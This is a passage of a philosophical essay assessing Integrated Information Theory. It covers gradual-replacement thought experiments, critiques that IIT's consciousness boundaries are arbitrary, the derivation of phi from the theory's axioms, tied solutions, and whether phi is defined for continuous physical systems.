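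The two views separate when a new part gets the right state in some other way. Take the copying pair with both units ON, and give B a part that copies A with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise follows an outside source. The right state for B is always ON, so the source only has to stay ON. The pair's behaviour is the same for every *q*, unless someone disturbs it. Its φs under the 2023 formula, for *q* above zero, is

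φs = log₂ [ 2 / (1 + *q*) ] / (1 + *q*)

This value falls from 0.78 at *q* = 0.1 to 0.28 at 0.5, 0.04 at 0.9 and zero at 1. Here IIT implies the fading that Chalmers considers implausible.

Replacing whole units can have a more sudden effect. In a ring of copying units, replacing one unit with a part that takes its state from outside turns the rest into a chain and eliminates the only complex. In a denser network, the remaining units may form a smaller complex, which shrinks as replacement continues. This complex may also split in two or lose several units at once, when another candidate set of units has more integrated information.

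A functionalist can object that these parts are not proper replacements, since they do not respond to their neighbours and would respond wrongly after a disturbance. Cerullo's version avoids this objection. Tiny robots replace the cells, but a conventional computer works out their responses with a feedforward program and sends them by radio. Cerullo says the hybrid of cells and robots has zero Φ, so its experience must fade while its behaviour stays the same.

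The claim of zero is too strong for the intermediate steps, because the remaining cells still act on one another and can form a complex. As with the auditory implant, loops that run through the new parts and back to the cells may also count. After the last replacement, the result depends on how the computer and the robots are wired. If they have the same bottlenecks as the computer that Findlay and colleagues analysed, then under IIT they would form at most many small complexes. Cerullo is therefore right that, under IIT, the person's experience would have to shrink, break up or end at some point during the replacement without any change in what the person says.

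Chalmers's dancing qualia thought experiment makes the same point. The surgeon leaves the old circuit in place beside its replacement, and someone switches control back and forth between them. If the two circuits supported different experiences, the person's experience would change with every switch, but the person would never notice. IIT predicts no change if the replacement chips have the same wiring as the cells. With Cerullo's radio-controlled parts, it predicts that units leave or rejoin the complex at each switch.

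IIT partly explains why nobody would notice. Albantakis and colleagues predict that someone who completely loses part of the main complex is unaware that anything is missing, a condition they call absolute agnosia. The remaining complex has a whole experience of its own, with no gap where the lost part was. But a patient with ordinary brain damage usually stops describing what they can no longer experience, and absolute agnosia does not explain why the person with the replacement parts goes on describing it in detail.

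A supporter of IIT can point out that, as with the auditory implant, the design of the parts guarantees these descriptions, so they are not evidence either way. This reply weakens Chalmers's argument, which relies on people being good judges of their own experience, but does not itself support IIT.

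## Whether the lines are arbitrary or sound

Critics who call IIT's lines arbitrary may mean at least four different things. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

| Complaint | What would make it succeed |
|---|---|
| The line is sharp where nature is gradual | Consciousness has borderline cases, or the line depends on a number that somebody picked |
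| The line follows a feature that makes no difference to what a system does | Systems that do the same thing must have the same experience |
| Other formulas would draw the line elsewhere | The axioms allow several formulas that disagree about which systems are conscious |
| The formula gives no single answer | The definition allows two verdicts on one system, or yields none for real objects |

### Sharp lines and gradual change

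IIT's formula contains no chosen threshold, so its lines aren't arbitrary in the way a voting age of 18 is, where a parliament could have picked 17 or 19 on much the same grounds. A set of units has a φs of zero if at least one cut makes no difference to it, and nobody had to decide how much difference is enough. The copying pair with a fading link stops being a complex at *r* = 0.5 because a link that is right half the time carries no information. Exclusion doesn't use a chosen number either. It draws the border around the set with the highest φs, even if a competing set's φs is only slightly lower.

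Exact zeros may be rarer in real devices than in diagrams. In an electronic circuit, a component usually draws a little current from the one that drives it, so some influence runs backwards. A physical version of the one-way pair would then have a very small φs instead of zero, and if neither unit affected itself, the pair would be a complex. On Barrett and colleagues' reading, IIT divides all matter into complexes without gaps, and most of these complexes have almost no content. If so, the lines that matter in nature are the borders between neighbouring complexes.

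Barrett and colleagues suggest that readers who dislike the idea of conscious specks of matter use the word "proto-consciousness" for what such specks have, and reserve "consciousness" for structures above a certain level of complexity. Somebody would have to choose that level, so IIT could no longer be defended on the grounds that it has no chosen cut-off.

Some philosophers argue that a true theory of consciousness has to draw a sharp line. They think experience can be faint, but that there is always a fact about whether it is present at all, just as a very dim lamp is still definitely on. Michael Antony, in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), considers what follows if our concept of a conscious state is sharp in this way and also correct. Many theories would then be false, because they tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties, which have vague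 boundaries.

Jonathan Simon gives a different argument in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017). For an ordinary word such as "bald", one can describe a borderline case in a way that shows any competent speaker why it is borderline, for instance by stating how many hairs a man has and where they grow. Simon thinks nobody can do this for "conscious". If zombies are conceivable, any physical description of a creature leaves open the possibility that it feels nothing, so the description cannot show that the creature is a borderline case.

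If Antony's premise or Simon's conclusion is right, IIT's sharp lines are not an objection to it. They don't support it either, since a theory that required ten million active cells in a workspace would draw an equally sharp line. IIT has one advantage over the theories Antony criticises, because φs is exact once the table of transitions is given. But the table presupposes definite units, and it is unclear which molecules belong to a nerve cell. IIT's search for the right units would have to resolve that too.

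On the other side, Schwitzgebel argues in *Borderline Consciousness* (2023) that the least implausible view is that some cases fall between conscious and not conscious. Brains and behaviour change gradually between species and as an embryo grows, so the alternatives are that very few creatures are conscious, that everything is, or that consciousness appears suddenly somewhere along the way. Some object that nobody can imagine a borderline experience. He replies that it is unfair to demand this, because imagining what a state is like from the inside already treats it as a definite experience.

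Simon's argument should persuade only people who find zombies conceivable, and Schwitzgebel's depends on there being no natural place for a sudden change. IIT offers such a place, but it is an odd one, because in the two-unit example a one-point change in a probability moved a unit out of the conscious system while nothing else important changed in the network. The objection to sharp lines is therefore stronger against the borders set by exclusion than against the line at zero integrated information.

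A revised formula could blur those borders, for example by letting units belong to a complex to some degree, but it would then conflict with the axiom that every experience is definite. If consciousness does have borderline cases, revising the formula without also revising that axiom will not help.

### Lines that behaviour does not show

Zoologists class whales with cows and bats, although a whale lives much more like a shark. The line follows ancestry, and it is a good line because ancestry explains many other things about whales, such as their lungs, their milk and the bones in their flippers. A line can be sound without matching the most visible behaviour, provided it helps explain other things.

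IIT's lines also follow a physical difference that an experimenter can detect. Turning one unit ON was enough to tell the chain counter from the ring counter, and the dispute about labels was ultimately about the same difference. Albantakis and colleagues point out that enough manipulation of a system's parts would reveal all of its causal powers. The feature therefore affects how a system responds when someone interferes with its parts, even though it doesn't affect what the whole system does without interference.

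A critic who makes this complaint has to show that such a difference cannot matter to experience. Simply assuming that experience follows function would restate functionalism, which supporters of IIT reject. They hold, as Albantakis and colleagues put it, that "consciousness is about being, not doing". Albantakis and colleagues' most extreme example is a system that has settled into one state and never leaves it. They think this system might have an experience of "pure presence", like one that some meditators describe, even though it does nothing. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that experience follows function, rather than assuming it, but his argument depends on trusting people's reports.

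Ancestry explains many independent facts about whales that people could check, and IIT's line does not yet have that kind of support. The line fits the evidence from the cerebellum and from deep sleep, but so do rival theories. IIT's most distinctive classifications are hard to test because they concern systems whose reports the theory already discounts. The complaint that the line is arbitrary has not succeeded, but supporters of IIT have not shown that the line marks a difference in experience.

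Revising the formula could not settle this. A measure that gave all three tollbooth counters the same value could not depend on how units encode states. Hanson and Walker's group complexity is one such measure. To adopt one, supporters would have to give up the claim that an experience is identical to the causal structure of particular units.

### From the axioms to the formula

If the axioms led to only one formula, the lines it draws would be as secure as the axioms. The philosopher Tim Bayne doubts that the axioms can provide this support. In *On the Axiomatic Foundations of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2018), he argues that some of them are not self-evident truths about consciousness and that others hardly constrain a theory. For instance, it is hard to deny that every experience is "this one", but every pebble is also the particular pebble it is. Getting from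 that axiom to a formula about probabilities requires adding a good deal. Bayne would rather treat consciousness as a natural kind, whose nature researchers discover by investigation, as zoologists did with whales.

Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, examines the step from the exclusion axiom to its postulate. In IIT 3.0, the postulate allows each group of units only one cause and one effect, those with the highest integrated information. Oizumi and colleagues defended this limit with Occam's razor, the advice not to multiply causes without need. Moon objects that having as few causes as possible does not mean having exactly one.

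Moon offers another argument. Suppose one group of units had two cause-effect pairs and contributed to a woman's visual experience through both, one producing red and the other blue. Part of her visual field would then be red and blue at once, which the axiom forbids. Moon argues that the two colors could not blend into purple, because only integration can merge information, and integration takes place between groups of units, never inside a single one.

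That answer comes from IIT, and so does the assumption that each cause-effect pair adds its own quality to the experience. The argument shows that the postulate fits well with the rest of the theory. It gives someone who accepts the axiom but doubts IIT no reason to accept the postulate.

Albantakis and colleagues make a stronger claim for the way IIT 4.0 measures information. They cite a proof that only one measure has three properties: it is zero only if the system makes no difference, it concerns one specific state, and it rises when one adds reliable units and falls when one adds random ones. For example, a unit whose next state is certain counts for 1 ibit. Adding a second unit that behaves like a coin toss lowers the value to ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 0.5 ibits, whereas a measure in ordinary bits would stay at 1.

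This choice can greatly change where a complex's border falls. In the grid of a million gates that each fail once in a thousand steps, patches of around 500 gates had the highest φs under the 2023 formula, because the factor in front of the logarithm shrinks as a patch grows. Without that factor, φs would keep rising with size, and the whole grid would be the complex. Supporters can argue that randomness should count against a system because the system has to settle on one state from its own point of view. But the axiom is only that experience exists for itself, and a person could accept that without accepting a penalty for randomness.

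The proof also covers only one part of the calculation. Albantakis and colleagues note that their formula on the cause side is not strictly the measure that the proof singles out, and they list the treatment of background units among the choices that remain open. The treatment of background units affects the counters. Suppose the ring that counts to four advances only when a coin arrives, like the tollbooth. IIT 4.0 holds the input in its present state when it calculates effects, so φs is zero at any step without a coin. For causes, it weighs the states that the input might have had one step earlier. Giving both input states equal weight for effects as well as causes would make φs about 0.21 ibits at every step. The ring would then no longer switch between being a conscious whole and not being one, though the chain would still score zero.

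Aaronson took the theory's many upgrades as a sign that the postulates do not fix Φ, and he also asked why the formula considered only cuts into two parts. IIT 4.0 allows any number of parts, which removes that oddity and confirms that the earlier formula was not inevitable. The revision by Mayner and colleagues is a clearer case, because they kept the five properties of experience and changed only the mathematics, to fit those properties better. That change alone reclassified the perfect copying pair from conscious to unconscious.

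A formula can also fail to measure what its designers intended. *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure* tests the idea that integrated information reflects cooperation among diverse parts. In one of its small networks, every unit only copies one other unit, so the parts are all alike and cooperate as little as possible. Under the older measure, this network's lowest score was 2 bits, which was higher than any score of the networks it was compared with. This criticism applies only partly to IIT 4.0, because rings of copying units have a low Φ, but their φs can still be high.

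Practical measures also disagree. In *Measuring Integrated Information* (2019), Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett computed six candidate measures for simulated networks of eight units, and no two agreed consistently. According to Barrett and colleagues, changing one setting of a network often moves such measures in opposite directions. This is mainly a warning about experiments, because the six measures are simplified stand-ins for the full calculation, and the theory's supporters need not accept that all six are equally faithful to its axioms. But the disagreement does show that the everyday sense of "integration" is too loose to determine which formula is right.

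Barrett and colleagues also dispute using the total, Φ, to measure a state of consciousness. They would replace it with several quantities, including its average over time, how much the cause-effect structure varies, and how complex that structure is. A grid of inactive gates would have a high average but no variation and very little complexity, so they conclude that it has only a minimal form of consciousness. Their description uses the same structures as IIT 4.0 but gives a very different impression of the grid.

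The complaint that the lines are arbitrary is stronger against some lines than others. Every revision since 2014 has given feedforward networks without self-links a score of zero. The 2008 measure gave one-way networks a positive score, but Albantakis and colleagues date the first explicit statement of the axioms to IIT 3.0, so that measure is not a rival derived from them. To show that this line is arbitrary, a critic would need a formula that respects the axioms at least as well and gives such a network a positive score. The zero depends on one-way cuts, so those are the part to challenge. The complaint already succeeds against the borders of complexes, the amounts of experience and the status of deterministic networks, because reasonable choices have changed all of them. Another revision would only add another candidate formula. To answer the complaint, the theory's defenders would need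 to prove that the axioms permit only one formula, or at least that all the permitted formulas agree on the line in question.

### Tied solutions

A definition that selects the largest of several values gives no single answer when two of them tie for largest. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, found such ties in the three-gate network that Oizumi and colleagues used to introduce IIT 3.0. One of its gates, A, turns ON if at least one of B and C was ON. When A is ON, its cause could be the previous state of B, of C, or of both together. All three have the same integrated information, 0.1667. But Φ in IIT 3.0 also depends on how far the chosen cause departs from chance, and this distance is 0.1667 for B or C alone and 0.3333 for the two together.

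Oizumi and colleagues choose the largest set of units in such cases because it specifies information about more of the system. Krohn and Ostwald prefer the smallest because multiplying causes goes against the theory itself. Even then, B and C remain tied. Moon reports that an early paper by Tononi considered ties that remain after larger sets are preferred. Tononi answered that only one candidate is realised at a time, "although which one is indeterminate".

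The tie in that network changes a value, but Hanson and Walker showed that ties can also change whether a system counts as conscious. For *On the Non-uniqueness Problem in Integrated Information Theory* (2023), they wrote a program that finds every value of Φ that the IIT 3.0 definition allows. They found that the values in earlier publications had been selected from several equally valid ones. The same system often had both a Φ of zero and a positive Φ, so the theory classed it as unconscious or conscious depending on which value was chosen.

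A network of two units shows how this happens. Each unit turns ON if at least one of the two was ON, and both are ON now. Unit A's own previous state, B's previous state, and the two together are tied as A's cause, and there is a similar tie for its effect. If each unit's cause and effect are its own past and future states, cutting the links between the units changes none of them, and Φ is zero. If each unit's cause and effect include both units, the cut changes them, and Φ is positive.

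The rule that favours larger sets therefore classifies this pair as conscious. Krohn and Ostwald avoid the ambiguity by redefining Φ as the total integrated information that the concepts lose under the cut. Their definition gives the pair a single value, zero, because each unit still has an equally strong cause and effect of its own after the cut. These two repairs to the same formula classify the pair in opposite ways, so removing the ambiguity does not settle which formula is correct.

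IIT 4.0 handles this pair differently, calculating φs for the whole pair before the causes and effects of single units. Since both units are ON, each would turn ON again even if a coin toss replaced its input from the other. A cut therefore makes no difference to the effect, so φs is zero however one resolves the ties.

Other ties remain in IIT 4.0. Suppose each of two units turns ON if exactly one of the two was ON, and both are now OFF. The previous state could have been both OFF or both ON, and these two candidate causes have equal intrinsic information. Under the 2023 formula, φs is 1 ibit with either cause, so the pair is a complex in both cases. But its Φ is twice as large if the cause is "both OFF", because the cause of the pair's one distinction then matches its effect, and the distinction forms a relation with itself. Random errors in the units would not break the tie, because "both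 OFF" and "both ON" would still lead to the present state equally often.

Under Albantakis and colleagues' rule, the system specifies whichever of the tied causes gives the highest φs and, if a tie remains, the highest Φ. Here that is "both OFF". If several causes still tie, they expect the resulting structures to be identical from the system's own perspective, so that the tie exists only for an outside observer. They expect this of highly symmetrical systems in general but do not prove it.

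By contrast, when overlapping candidate systems tie, the theory excludes all of them and selects the next best. Moon had proposed a similar rule for tied causes in IIT 3.0. If a group of units has two equally strong causes, removing either one leaves the other to produce the same effect. Neither therefore makes a difference, and in IIT, what makes no difference does not exist. Moon would then select the strongest cause that is not tied with another.

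The same reasoning would imply that if two bullets strike a man at the same moment and each would have killed him, neither had anything to do with his death, which is strange. The weaker cause that Moon counts instead would also fail the test, because removing it changes nothing while the two stronger ones are present. The rule for overlapping systems is similarly awkward, since it lets a less integrated system exist because two more integrated ones cancel each other out.

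These rules could still make every verdict unique, and a revised formula could in principle fully answer the complaint about ties. Albantakis and colleagues still list how to resolve ties as an open question. Exact ties between overlapping systems should also be rare outside symmetrical diagrams, since, as Moon notes, noise might resolve many of them. But when a tie is broken in a physical network, a tiny difference between two links decides which system is conscious. This replaces the ambiguity with the kind of sudden jump at a border that made sharp lines look suspicious.

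### Systems without a score

Ties concern networks for which the calculation works. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano made a broader claim in the title of their 2019 paper, *The Phi Measure of Integrated Information Is Not Well-Defined for General Physical Systems*. The calculation needs the probability of each next state given only the present one. Many descriptions of physical systems do not provide these probabilities, because the next state also depends on earlier ones.

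The difficulty appears in a simple device that steps through three positions in turn, with a lamp that shines only in the third. An observer who records only the lamp sees dark, dark, lit, in a repeating sequence. When the lamp is dark, the next state depends on whether it was lit a step earlier, so the table of transitions has no definite entry for "dark" until someone decides how much weight to give each of the two dark positions.

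IIT compares descriptions at every scale, so it cannot leave out the problematic ones. Barrett and colleagues repeat the argument in 2026 and apply it to brains, since the usual descriptions of brain activity have this kind of memory. Barrett and Mediano had considered treating all histories as equally likely, but the result may not converge as one includes more of the past. For example, it does not converge for a random walk, in which something moves one step left or right at random each time.

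A supporter can answer that the lamp is a bad choice of unit and that the analysis should start from its smaller parts. Mayner and colleagues summarise a method of this kind, which calculates the probabilities of sequences of small-scale states and then groups them into states of larger units. Giving the lamp's two dark positions equal weight would make its next state lit with probability ½. The method removes the ambiguity whenever there is a bottom level of separate units with a finite number of states and no memory. All of IIT's worked examples have such a level by design.

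Physical systems may not have discrete states. Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields, and that even the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane varies continuously. IIT gives every possible state equal weight, which is impossible for a quantity whose range is unlimited. Dividing the range into steps helps only if the result does not depend on the size of the steps. Barrett and colleagues are unsure whether IIT's scores stay within bounds as the steps get finer.

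If each unit in the copying pair holds one of *q* values and copies perfectly, φs under the 2023 formula is 2 log₂ *q* ibits. This is 2 ibits for two values and 20 for 1,024, and it grows without limit as *q* increases. In the simple case, noise prevents this unlimited growth. If copying is accurate only to within a certain distance, dividing the range of values into very fine steps makes any exact value improbable, and φs falls. It is highest when the steps are roughly the size of the error. The formula may therefore give sensible results for some continuous systems, but a few such examples don't provide a general definition.

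Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge the issue when they ask whether a finite set of elementary units is compatible with current physics. So for general physical systems, the complaint that the formula gives no answer is currently correct. It has limited effect on the paired networks, because the tables for the counters and the copying pair are complete and their scores follow from the definition, apart from ties. The classifications of a brain, a transistor circuit or a million-gate grid are inferred from such models and are not yet backed by a defined value.

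Barrett and colleagues are undecided about whether a new formula will repair this. They think the only solution might be to work entirely with the structure of a system's state at a single instant. Such a theory would have to distinguish a ring from a chain by their physical layout rather than by how they would respond to a disturbance, so it might classify the paired networks differently. Barrett and colleagues add that even if a revised calculation worked for every physical system, its supporters would still have to prove that no other calculation fits the axioms.
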